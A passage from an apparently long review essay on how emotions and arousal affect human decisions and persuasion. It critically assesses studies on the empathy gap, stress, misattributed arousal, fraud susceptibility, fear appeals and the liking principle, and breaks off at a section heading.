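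Integral feelings are more likely to help because they come from the matter being judged. They arrive quickly and sum up past experience that a person may not be able to list. Someone who feels uneasy with a charming salesman may have noticed him avoiding a question about fees. Schwarz and Clore make the same point about moods, arguing that using one's feelings is a sensible habit as long as they usually concern whatever one is thinking about.

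But an integral feeling can also mislead. Wake and her co-authors cite research on breast cancer screening, where the fears all concern the decision at hand. A woman may be afraid of having cancer, of a painful examination or of learning the result. Such fears can lead one woman to book an appointment and another to put it off. Each fear accurately reflects something the woman wants to avoid, but she can judge whether to go only by estimating what she would gain from screening.

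## Do people decide differently when strongly aroused?

Film clips leave most people mildly cheerful or uneasy, and moods that mild had little effect on decisions about unrelated gambles. Hunger, terror and craving are far stronger. Much of the research on these states builds on the work of the economist George Loewenstein, who wanted to know why people do things they know they will regret.

### Visceral states and the empathy gap

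*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) describes a former heroin user who, after a long abstinence, rushed out to find the drug even though he knew it would be a disaster. Loewenstein argues that a strong visceral state narrows attention. People in such a state think about whatever would relieve it, and care much more about relief now than tomorrow. They also become more selfish, which may be why interrogators have used hunger and lack of sleep to make prisoners betray their friends.

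This narrowing is selective. A hungry man becomes impatient about food, but Loewenstein expected him to choose as usual between money today and money next month, as long as he could not spend the money on food. On this account, sexual arousal should change decisions about sex but not decisions about savings.

The effect also depends on how strong the feeling is. A slightly sleepy person may sensibly leave work early. Someone sleepier can switch off the alarm and miss a meeting, and an exhausted driver can fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

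Calm people underestimate how strongly arousal will affect them, an error known as the hot-cold empathy gap. Loewenstein cites a study in which most pregnant women said they did not want anaesthesia during childbirth, but most then reversed the decision once labour had begun. Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because women who had given birth before also changed their minds. None of them did so in the days before labour, which suggests that the approach of the event was not enough to change their minds. In another example, from *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006), heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as addicts who were still waiting for their maintenance dose.

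Loewenstein thought that con men and high-pressure salespeople stir up greed or pity and then insist on an answer before the feeling fades. He offered this as an observation, without experimental evidence.

### The Berkeley experiment

Ariely and Loewenstein tested the account on sexual arousal, which researchers can induce strongly without doing much harm. They recruited 35 male undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, and lent each a laptop to use in private at home. In the aroused session, each student masturbated while looking at erotic photographs and could answer questions only while he rated his arousal at 75% or more of the maximum. In the ordinary session, he just answered the questions.

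Eleven of the men did only the ordinary session. The main comparison uses the other 24, who answered in both states, at least a day apart. They answered by moving a marker along a scale from 0 ("no") through 50 ("possibly") to 100 ("yes"). Twenty questions were about how appealing various activities and partners were, five were about what a man would do to obtain sex, and eight were about unsafe sex.

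| Question (shortened) | Average when not aroused | Average when aroused |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeal** | | |
| Would it be fun to tie up your partner? | 47 | 75 |
| Can you imagine sex with a 50-year-old woman? | 28 | 55 |
| Do you prefer sex with the light on? | 52 | 50 |
| **Lengths he would go to** | | |
| Would you falsely say you loved her? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying after she says "no"? | 20 | 45 |
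| Would you slip her a drug? | 5 | 26 |
| **Unsafe sex** | | |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use one even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |

Arousal raised the men's answers to nearly all the questions about appeal and to all five about obtaining sex. The average for those five rose from 31 to 51. The eight questions on unsafe sex showed no overall change, but that average means little because "yes" was the cautious answer to some and the reckless answer to others. Answers to all four questions about condoms shifted towards less use. The men's knowledge about pregnancy and infection hardly changed. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that arousal affects how much people care about the risks without changing what they know about them.

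These effects are very large, but they come from a very small sample of male students at one university. Nobody could check that the men had followed the instructions. They also knew what the session was about, so demand effects are possible. Ariely and Loewenstein considered whether arousal merely made the men more willing to admit to things. They argued that answers to the most embarrassing questions should then have shifted most, but the shifts were similar across questions.

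The more basic problem is that every answer was hypothetical. If a man gives 20 when calm and 45 when aroused, one of his predictions must be wrong, but we cannot tell which without seeing what he does. Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that the aroused answers were closer to the truth, but acknowledged that they could not show it. The experiment is consistent with an empathy gap but does not demonstrate one. The childbirth study is better evidence on this point, because the women were in labour when they changed their minds.

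### Repeating it in the laboratory

Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, noticed another weakness. The aroused men had to switch between photographs, an arousal meter and the questions, all with one hand, while the men who weren't aroused only had to answer the questions. Distracted people may click more or less at random, which pulls their average towards the middle of the scale. On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected a rise, the average rose from 36 to 53, which is the kind of shift that careless clicking would produce.

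Imhoff and Schmidt therefore played erotic or neutral stories to men and women in a laboratory, with 84 people in one experiment and 86 in another. They asked sexual questions from the Berkeley study, and also asked about non-sexual behaviour that people usually hold back from because others would disapprove. Careless clicking should have raised both sets of answers, but only the sexual answers rose, in women as well as men, as Loewenstein's idea of selective narrowing would predict.

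But Imhoff and Schmidt had dropped 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second, either because an erotic story had not aroused them or because they were aroused without one. As the exciting-film example showed, this kind of selection can produce a difference by itself. With everyone included, the gap between the groups was still in the predicted direction, but it shrank from roughly 0.7 standard deviations to 0.4 in the first experiment and from about 0.6 to 0.35 in the second. The first result was then only just significant, and the second was not significant (p = .11).

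*Love on the Brain*, a replication at Victoria University of Wellington with 91 men and women, also found a smaller effect than the original. Some participants felt anger or amusement instead of sexual arousal, which gave the study useful comparison groups. More impulsive people gave riskier answers. However, the bodily measures of arousal did not agree with what participants reported, so it is hard to know how aroused they were.

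The largest of these replications found no effect. In *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making* (2021), Crosby, Buss and colleagues showed 70 men and 70 women ten minutes of film, the last six of which showed either nature or a couple having sex. They then asked the five Berkeley questions about obtaining sex. People who saw the erotic film scored an average of 2.7 points lower than those who saw the nature film, with a confidence interval from 7.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. In the Berkeley study, men's scores had risen by 20 points when they were aroused. Crosby and her colleagues wondered whether their study was too small, but the interval's upper limit of 1.7 rules out anything close to the original effect under their conditions.

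They also suggest that their participants were not aroused enough. The average was 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 7, well short of the 75% required at Berkeley. Loewenstein's emphasis on intensity makes this plausible, but answers still shifted in Imhoff and Schmidt's first experiment, where the erotic stories produced an average of only 32 out of 100. The two teams measured arousal differently, and Imhoff and Schmidt left out the most explicitly coercive questions. So mild arousal may affect what people find appealing before it affects whether they would deceive or coerce someone, though nobody has tested this directly.

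Among those who saw the erotic film, Crosby and colleagues did find that the more aroused people were more willing to coerce someone. They describe this as a conceptual replication of the Berkeley study, but it is much weaker evidence because, as Imhoff and Schmidt had pointed out about earlier research of this kind, people who mind coercion less may also become aroused more easily. In the second experiment of a master's thesis, *The Effect of Sexual Arousal on Risky Decision-Making* (2010), Kennedy likewise found that participants' condition made no difference to their decisions.

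Sexual arousal probably changes what people say they would do about sex. When the arousal is moderate, the change is probably well under 20 points on a 100-point scale. None of the experiments that repeated the Berkeley questions can show how much arousal changes what people actually do.

### Does sexual arousal affect other choices?

Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that their aroused students were more short-sighted and took more risks with hypothetical sums of money. This is evidence against narrowing being as selective as Loewenstein thought, because narrowing that selective should not affect how people handle money.

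Lui and Hsu (2018), in *Viewing sexual images is associated with reduced physiological arousal response*, gave 34 men HK$50 each in real money and showed them sexy or neutral pictures of women. After each picture, a man could accept or refuse a gamble, and each gamble appeared once after a sexy picture and once after a neutral one. The men gambled about equally often in both cases, but their sweating differed. Losses normally made their hands sweat more than gains did, and this difference was smaller after sexy pictures.

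Two other experiments measured choices and found more of an effect. Crosby and colleagues cite one in which aroused men and women made riskier plays at blackjack, but that difference is also not statistically significant when participants who reported too little arousal are included. *Sexual picture processing interferes with decision-making under ambiguity* paired sexual pictures with particular decks in a card game. People chose worse when the pictures went with the losing decks than when they went with the winning ones. This fits Loewenstein's account quite well, because the picture was part of what the player got by choosing the deck.

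### Stress and risk

Acute stress is an unpleasant form of high arousal. Researchers can induce it with the speech task or by having people hold a hand in ice-cold water. Stress also raises cortisol, a hormone that can be measured in saliva. Most stress experiments record actual choices, often for real money, so they avoid the main weakness of the Berkeley study.

In *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* (2016), Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 datasets with 1,829 participants. Stressed people made slightly riskier and more reward-seeking decisions, by 0.17 standard deviations. If half of a calm group would take a gamble, a shift of that size would mean about 57% of a stressed group would take it. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations where taking risks was a losing strategy and practically zero elsewhere.

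Results from individual experiments conflict even on whether stress increases or reduces risk taking. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) found that stress made people take more risks for gains, but only among those whose cortisol had risen strongly, so the result again depends on selecting people by their reaction. *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues, 2016) tested 26 people two hours after the stress and found that they took fewer risks for gains. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) had a larger sample and a better design. Its 120 participants came on two days and had either the ice-water test or a harmless substitute on each, so many served as their own comparison. Stress had no effect on their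 choices.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 11 studies, found that stress did not consistently change how people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, whether the sums were real or hypothetical. Loewenstein's theory would predict more impatience if stressed people wanted the money as a relief. Stress might still affect patience about food or drugs, where visceral states should matter most. There are also hints that it affects choices in more complicated games. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that stressed men chose options with long-term rewards less often and adjusted less to the risks they faced.

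### Stress and habit

Many psychologists accept that stress pushes people towards habits, mainly because of two experiments that Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf published in 2009 and 2010. In this research, a habit is a response that a cue triggers even when the person no longer wants the result, such as buying a pastry when passing a bakery just after a large lunch.

Participants in one study learned to choose symbols on a screen to get sips of chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, and went back to the symbols. Calm participants chose the symbol for the flavour they had just eaten less often than before, while stressed participants kept choosing it.

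Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments exactly, with 80 people in one and 95 in the other, and registered their plans in advance. The stress procedure worked and participants learned the symbols, but the calm participants also kept choosing the flavour they were sick of. Because they already behaved as stressed people were expected to, the experiments could not show whether stress made a difference. The researchers suggest that filling up on oranges may have put people off both drinks.

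Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used money instead of food. They trained 129 people for 784 trials to press particular keys to win money or avoid losing it, then gave them a new goal that sometimes required the opposite key. The old training interfered with the new goal, but no more for people who had been through a stress test than for the others. They calculated that the experiment had about a 90% chance or better of detecting even a small effect. Some earlier studies found a shift towards habit only in people with poor working memory or a strong cortisol response. This may be a real pattern, or it may come from looking at many subgroups.

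The tasks are also in doubt. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which extra training alone failed to make behaviour more habitual. *The evaluation of devaluation* questions whether one standard laboratory task measures human habits at all. Stress may well make people fall back on routine, but the laboratory evidence is much less secure than textbooks suggest.

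### Simple and complex tasks

Arousal can also improve performance. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the brighter of two boxes by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but moderate shocks worked best when the difference was hard to see.

In 1959 the psychologist James Easterbrook proposed that people take in less of what is around them as their arousal rises, an explanation Loewenstein later built on. Someone doing a simple task needs to notice only one or two things, so missing the rest removes distractions. A complex task requires attention to many things at once, so beyond a certain level of arousal the person starts to miss ones that matter. Fear may therefore help someone run faster from a fire but make it harder for them to find the relevant clause in their insurance policy.

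Yerkes and Dodson gave shocks of varying strength to a small number of mice. A 2009 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Ariely, Loewenstein and two colleagues is a closer test of how arousal affects people. The prospect of a very large bonus made students better at pressing two keys in alternation but worse at finding numbers that added up to ten. The experiment measured actual performance for real money, but the experimenters inferred arousal from the size of the bonus.

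### Mistaking the source of arousal

People cannot tell from a racing heart alone what caused it, so they may attribute it to the wrong thing. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed in 1962 that an emotion consists of bodily arousal plus the person's explanation for it. They injected male students with adrenaline and told them it was a vitamin. They warned some of them that their hearts would pound and their hands would shake, and told others nothing or something false. Each student then waited with an actor who either fooled about with paper aeroplanes or grew furious over a questionnaire.

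Students without a correct explanation for their arousal tended to take on the actor's mood more than those who had been warned. But students injected with salt water reported moods between those of the two groups, and did not differ reliably from the unwarned students who had received adrenaline. Later attempts to repeat the result had little success, and two published in 1979 found that unexplained arousal felt unpleasant even when the actor was cheerful. People seem less free to interpret their arousal than Schachter and Singer thought.

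In the most famous demonstration, in 1974, Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron had an attractive woman approach men on a narrow, swaying footbridge about 70 metres above the Capilano river, near Vancouver. She asked each man to write a short story about a picture and offered her telephone number in case he wanted to hear more about the study. She did the same on a solid bridge only three metres up. Of the men who took her number, 9 of 18 from the high bridge rang, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. Men on the high bridge also wrote stories with more sexual imagery. When the interviewer was a man, hardly any of the men from either bridge rang.

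The study counted telephone calls, which are real behaviour and so in one respect stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. But the difference would not have been significant if two fewer men from the high bridge had rung. The men also chose which bridge to cross, and those who cross a swaying bridge for fun may be bolder about ringing strangers. The interviewer knew which bridge she was on and may have behaved differently on each.

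To address self-selection, Dutton and Aron ran a second study at the high bridge only. Thirteen of the 20 men who took the interviewer's number while crossing rang, compared with 7 of the 23 who took it at least ten minutes after crossing, when they had had time to recover. This comparison removes most of the self-selection, but the interviewer could still have influenced the result. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned men in a laboratory to expect a strong or a weak electric shock, and those expecting the strong one rated a woman in the room as more attractive. Fear might still increase attraction without the men mistaking the source of their arousal. Douglas Kenrick and Robert Cialdini argued in 1977 that a frightened man likes a pleasant companion because she makes him feel safer.

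Craig Foster and colleagues' meta-analysis of 33 experiments, *Arousal and attraction* (1998), found that arousal from an unrelated source increased attraction on average. Most of the experiments measured attraction through ratings. The effect appeared even when people could plainly see where the arousal came from, which misattribution alone cannot explain. Foster's group proposed that arousal automatically strengthens whatever response a person is already inclined to make, and that people partly correct for this when they notice the real cause.

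In a 1981 experiment by Gregory White and colleagues, men ran on the spot for either two minutes or fifteen seconds and then watched a video of a woman. The longer run intensified their reactions, making them like an attractive woman more and an unattractive one less.

The psychologist Dolf Zillmann called this carryover of arousal "excitation transfer" and worked out when it should happen. Arousal from exercise fades over several minutes, but people feel they have recovered before their bodies have. In a 1975 experiment, Zillmann and his colleagues showed men an erotic film at different times after cycling. Right after cycling, the men knew the exercise was making their hearts race, and it did not affect their ratings of the film. A few minutes later, when they felt calm but their hearts were still beating faster than usual, they found the film more exciting. Once they had fully recovered,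 the effect was gone.

Zillmann had already found a similar effect on behaviour in a 1972 experiment. Among men who had been provoked, those who had just cycled hard gave the person who provoked them stronger electric shocks than those who had rested. Exercise made little difference when the men had not been provoked.

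## Does arousal make people easier to persuade?

Few of the experiments on strong arousal included an attempt to persuade the participants, but many swindlers stir up their victims' emotions before trying to persuade them. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, cite undercover recordings of telephone fraudsters who excited people with the prospect of wealth and hurried them by claiming the product was running out. They also cite a study of sales agents who learned to put older customers into an "emotional ether" before selling them bogus annuities. These tactics suggest that swindlers believe arousal makes people easier to persuade. To test that belief, we need a theory of how persuasion works and experiments that compare aroused people with calm ones.

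### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

The best-known theory is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message, for example by checking its claims against what one already knows. According to the model, people do this when they have a reason to care and can follow the argument. Otherwise they rely on cues, such as the speaker's reputation, the number of arguments or a pleasant tune. Most people do some of each, in proportions that depend on the situation.

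In an experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman published in 1981, students heard a proposal that their university introduce a comprehensive final exam. Some heard that it might start the following year, in time to affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. When the exam was close, strong arguments persuaded students far more than weak ones, and it made little difference who had written them. When it was ten years away, the quality of the arguments mattered less, and students agreed more if the proposal came from an expert commission than from a secondary-school class.

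Petty and Cacioppo argued that opinions people form by weighing arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than opinions based on a cue. A cue can therefore be enough for a swindler who wants a signature today, but probably not for a health campaign that wants people to exercise for years.

### How an emotion can affect persuasion

Petty and his later collaborators described several ways an emotion can change the outcome of an attempt to persuade. For example, a couple at a timeshare sales presentation might be excited because the host has just told them they have won a prize.

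If buyers are barely listening to a sales pitch for a holiday flat, their excitement can act as a cue, so that the flat seems good because they feel good. If they are thinking hard, the same feeling can act as an argument, because they want an exciting holiday and the flat seems to offer one. Excitement can also change how much they think, perhaps by distracting them from asking about the annual charge. Or it can bias their thinking, so that they go through the offer carefully but keep remembering happy summers, and the charge seems reasonable.

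Finally, an emotion can change how confident people are in what they think. Pablo Briñol, Petty and Jamie Barden tested this in 2007 by making people happy or sad after they had read a message. Happy people relied more on the thoughts they'd had about the message, so the strength of its arguments affected them more than it affected sad people. On this account, a host who announces the prize after the couple have spotted the annual charge may only make them surer of their objection.

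The model predicts that which of these happens depends on how much people are thinking. An emotion should act as a cue when they think very little, and as an argument or a bias when they think a lot. When they think a moderate amount, it can increase or reduce how much they think. Without this condition, the theory would be almost impossible to refute, because nearly any result would match one of the possibilities. Researchers therefore need to establish how carefully people were thinking as well as whether they agreed.

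### Does arousal reduce scrutiny?

To measure scrutiny, researchers give some people strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak ones. People who weigh the arguments agree much more with the strong ones, while people who rely on cues respond to both about equally. Researchers can then test whether the difference in agreement shrinks when people are aroused. The table gives invented figures for average agreement on a scale from 0 to 10.

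| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm people | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Aroused people, if arousal reduces scrutiny | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Aroused people, if arousal makes them more agreeable | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A researcher who used only weak arguments would see agreement rise from 3 to 4 in both cases and could not tell the two explanations apart. The difference matters in practice because reduced scrutiny helps people with weak arguments and harms people with strong ones.

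David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes reported in 1988 that high arousal reduces scrutiny. They used exercise to produce moderate or high bodily arousal and then showed people an advertisement. The strength of the ad's arguments had more influence on the moderately aroused people, while the endorser's fame had more influence on the highly aroused people. This fits Easterbrook's idea that people take in less as their arousal rises.

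In 1990 Herbert Bless and colleagues found that strong arguments persuaded sad students more than weak arguments did, while happy students responded to both about equally. But Duane Wegener, Petty and Stephen Smith found in 1995 that happy people examine a message carefully when they expect it to keep them happy. They may skim a depressing message to avoid spoiling their mood, even though they are capable of following it.

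*Challenge and threat motivation* (Fonseca, Blascovich and Garcia-Marques, 2014) compared two states that both involve arousal. People feel challenged when they think they can cope with a task, and threatened when they think they can't. The heart beats faster and harder in both states. In a challenged person, it pumps out more blood and the arteries relax; in a threatened person, the arteries stay tight or tighten further. The researchers asked 52 students to judge which of two shapes was larger, and made the task easy for some and hard for others. The students then read strong or weak arguments against restricting industry to reduce acid rain.

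Strong arguments tended to persuade the threatened students more than weak ones did, but this was not true of the challenged students. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that people who feel challenged process a message superficially. In a second experiment with 98 students, they found a similar pattern when an observer sat in the room. Students who worked alone were less engaged in the task, and the quality of the arguments made no difference to them.

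This evidence is thin, because each group had only about 12 or 13 students. Even among the threatened students, the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments narrowly missed significance in the first experiment (p = .076) and was borderline in the second (p = .050). The results for the challenged students are also puzzling. Superficial reading should make strong and weak arguments equally persuasive, but judging by the size of the reported interactions, weak arguments persuaded these students slightly more in both experiments. Even so, the study counts against the idea that arousal by itself makes people careless, because the threatened students were physically aroused and seem to have read more carefully.

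### An experiment on fraud

Kircanski and colleagues tested how arousal affects responses to real misleading advertisements. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40, who played a rigged computer game in which they had to press a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it. To excite some players, the researchers made them lose a fairly large sum, such as $5, and then win money in small steps to the sound of clapping or a cash register. To anger others, they let them win a large sum and then made them lose money gradually to booing or a buzzer. A third group won or lost very little and heard no sounds.

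After each of the eight rounds, players spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had identified as misleading. One claimed that a product would greatly improve a car's fuel economy, and others promoted a diet pill, luggage and a doll. Players rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed a claim in the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost were no concern.

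| Difference from the calm group | Excited group | Angry group |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | +0.49 (p = .021) | +0.50 (p = .019) |
| Belief in the claim | +0.07 (p = .73) | +0.23 (p = .29) |

Both aroused groups were more inclined to buy, but neither believed the claims significantly more than the calm group did. Similarly, arousal had changed what the Berkeley students said they would do but hardly changed what they knew about pregnancy. If the result is right, arousal can raise the chance of a bad purchase without persuading people that the product works.

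But the figures leave out 92 of the 231 participants. The main analysis kept players in the excitement and anger conditions only if their feelings had moved at least half a point in the intended direction, and players in the calm condition only if their arousal had risen by less than that. This removed 45% of the players from each of the arousing conditions and 29% from the calm one. As the exciting-film example showed, selecting people this way can create a difference between groups that is due only to temperament. Kircanski and colleagues found no significant differences at the outset between the people they kept and those they dropped, but they did not measure how excitable people were.

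The results for all the participants are in a supplement. The article gives no figures from it and describes the effect only as "mitigated" when the analysis included everyone. Kircanski and colleagues take this as a sign that arousal was responsible, since the added participants had not felt it. But a difference in temperament would also produce a weaker effect in the full sample. Temperament could also explain why, in a further analysis, the players of the losing game whose arousal rose most were the most inclined to buy.

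Because all eight advertisements were misleading, the experiment also could not show whether aroused people scrutinised them less or would have been keener to buy anything, including honest products. Nobody bought anything, so we don't know how the ratings relate to actual spending. The arousal came from a game unrelated to the products, so the result depends on that arousal carrying over to how people judged them. The 7,000-person experiment found almost no sign of such carry-over in risky choices. A fraudster who says "you've won" excites his victim about the offer itself, which may well be more persuasive.

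Older participants reported a stronger intention to buy than younger ones by about half a point, whichever game they had played. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how quickly people processed information. *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, an issue brief about the same experiment, reported that excitement and anger affected only the older adults. The brief covered only the first four rounds and tested for an effect in each age group separately. The article used all eight rounds and found no significant difference between the age groups in the effect of excitement (p = .77) or anger (p = .50). The estimated effects in younger adults were also positive, at around 0.4 points. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another are not enough to show that the groups differ. However, with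 only 20 to 26 people left in each combination of age and game, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Here the fear is integral to the decision.

Early research suggested that communicators could easily frighten people too much to persuade them. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave secondary-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. The more frightening the lecture, the fewer students improved their habits. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they identified: frightened people avoided thinking about the topic, turned against the speaker, or forgot the message and played down the danger.

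The most comprehensive analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), is more favourable to fear appeals. It pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. With that shift, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average.

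Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones, and only partial support for the view that more fear always works better. For this comparison, they used only studies that tested several levels of fear, because researchers may disagree about whether a given message is moderate or mild.

Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. A leaflet about bowel cancer might add that readers can do the test at home and that early treatment often succeeds. Several theories hold that frightened people who see no remedy will resist the message instead of protecting themselves from the danger. The pooled studies support a weaker version of this, since appeals without efficacy statements still had some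 effect, but a smaller one. Fear appeals also worked better when they presented the danger as both serious and likely to affect the reader, when they recommended a single act such as a vaccination instead of a lasting habit, and when more of the audience were women.

None of this shows that arousal caused the persuasion. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, mostly to check that the message was frightening, so Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish the fear a message depicts from the fear people feel. A frightening leaflet usually also contains information. A woman who learns that one woman in fourteen develops breast cancer may book an examination because the risk is higher than she had thought, whether or not she feels afraid.

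Researchers also disagree about how strong the effect is when people have to act. The University of Waterloo lecture page *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these findings with a 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, in which threat had an effect only when people felt able to do something about it. Peters and his colleagues included only six studies because they required experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Those studies are too few to settle the question, but most of the larger literature does not address it.

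Research on vaccination has the same gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart about tetanus led to the same uptake with or without the frightening material.

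*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety experiments, discusses why a message that frightens people may not change their behaviour. It draws on Roy Baumeister's argument that emotions mostly influence behaviour indirectly, by helping people learn from their own actions. A driver who has a fright while overtaking on a bend may conclude that he should not do it again, but a driver watching a film about someone else's crash has made no such mistake to learn from.

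### Relief and guilt

Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, studied what happens when fear suddenly ends. They had in mind interrogations in which an uncooperative suspect starts to confess after a friendly officer takes over from a threatening one. They ran four field studies and a laboratory experiment. In one of the field studies, pedestrians crossing a road illegally heard a police whistle, looked round and saw no police officer. People who had just had this scare were more willing to fill in a questionnaire or give to charity. Relief seems to be essential, because motorists who still believed they had a parking fine became less willing to help.

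Dolinski, in *Two for the seesaw*, reports that fear followed by sudden relief also makes people more responsive to commands and suggestions. He proposes that people whose fear has abruptly lost its cause briefly can't think properly, so they agree out of habit. His group tested this in the four studies of *Fear-then-relief, mindlessness, and cognitive deficits*. When the experimenters got people to think before deciding, compliance fell to the level of the control group. In another study, people who had just been through fear and relief were slower to detect emotions on faces.

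The technique has worked with other frights too. Geertzema, in a Dutch student thesis, describes an experiment in which a blind man accosted shoppers, then apologised for his mistake when they turned round in alarm. A volunteer then asked them to buy and sign postcards for political prisoners, and they agreed more often than shoppers who had not been frightened. Dolinski and his collaborators ran most of these studies, so a large preregistered test by researchers outside the group would be especially valuable. The requests were also small and respectable, and a brief lapse of attention may be enough to make someone sign a postcard without being enough to make them hand over their savings.

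Guilt can also increase compliance, but experiments suggest that the effect depends on the request. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes a study by Nicolas Guéguen in which a woman asked passers-by to watch her bag, which had a package labelled as horse meat on top. A second woman then told them that people who eat horse meat should be ashamed. When a third woman asked them to sign a petition for animal rights, 70% signed, compared with 40% of people who had not experienced the scene. When the petition was about air pollution, the scene made no difference (35% compared with 37.5%). If arousal had simply made people more compliant, it should have increased signatures for both petitions.

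In another experiment that Dolinski describes, some participants accidentally knocked over a carefully sorted pile of computer cards. The experimenters then asked them to make phone calls. Those who had knocked over the cards agreed to make more calls than a control group when the calls were to remind people of an appointment, but not when they involved lying. People who feel guilty appear to want to do something that improves their opinion of themselves, and they can still refuse a request that wouldn't improve it.

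### When emotional messages backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That is true of the averages, but fear appeals have backfired in individual studies. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, increased people's belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

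Arousing messages can also make people suspicious. Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026), in *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, showed 86 students four videos encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. Two were hopeful throughout. The other two also dwelt on the concerts, matches and evenings with friends that students might lose. The mixed videos held the students' attention better and made their hands sweat more. But they also made the students more sceptical, averaging 2.82 on a 7-point scale compared with 2.15 for the hopeful videos. Students were also less favourable to the university's vaccine requirement after the mixed videos, though this effect was very small (5.63 compared with 5.85). Lee and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the change of tone made the attempt to persuade more obvious. The mixed videos also differed in content, so arousal may not have been the cause.

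A change of tone within a message can also help persuade people. Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021) made short films about stress at work for *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*. Every film began with frightening scenes and ended with the same advice, but the advice came with cheerful music and bright colours in some films and gloomier music and images in others. Among viewers for whom stress was a problem, those whose feelings improved during the film had more faith in the advice. Viewers with more faith in the advice were also more willing to follow it.

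Emotion seems to influence people most reliably when it concerns the matter at hand and agreeing can relieve it, as when a frightened patient can book a test or an embarrassed passer-by can sign a petition for animals. Arousal left over from something unrelated may make people keener to buy, but the best evidence comes from a selected part of one sample, and the arousal did not make them more gullible. The claim that arousal stops people from weighing arguments rests on a few small experiments with conflicting results. People are most likely to resist when a message offers no remedy or when they notice that someone is trying to manipulate their feelings, so a swindler has reason to hide the pressure behind a friendly manner.

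## When do liking and a counterpart's emotions lead people to concede?

People are more willing to say yes to someone they like. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who trained alongside salespeople and fundraisers to learn their methods, called this the liking principle. His best-known example is the Tupperware party, where guests buy plastic boxes at the home of a friend who gets a share of the takings. In 1990, Jonathan Frenzen and Harry Davis found that guests with closer ties to the hostess were more likely to buy.

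But the guests may be buying for reasons other than liking her. They will see her again, and she has probably bought things at their parties. To isolate the effect of liking, psychologists usually create it between strangers in a few minutes and then have one ask the other for a favour.

### Why liking might lead to a yes

Suppose a new colleague asks Maria to check a report this evening, and she agrees. She may be following a rule of thumb that you help your friends, and he seems enough like a friend for it to apply. She may feel she owes him something because he brought her coffee. She may want him to like her, or she may trust him and so believe him when he says it won't take long.

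These explanations lead to different predictions. If Maria is following a rule of thumb, a superficial resemblance to friendship should be enough to make her help, provided she doesn't think about it much. If she is repaying the coffee, she should also help a colleague she dislikes who brought her one. If she wants to be liked, she should be less helpful when the person asking will never find out whether she helped. And if she helps because she trusts him, she should become less willing once she discovers that he has a hidden motive.

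### Strangers who seem similar

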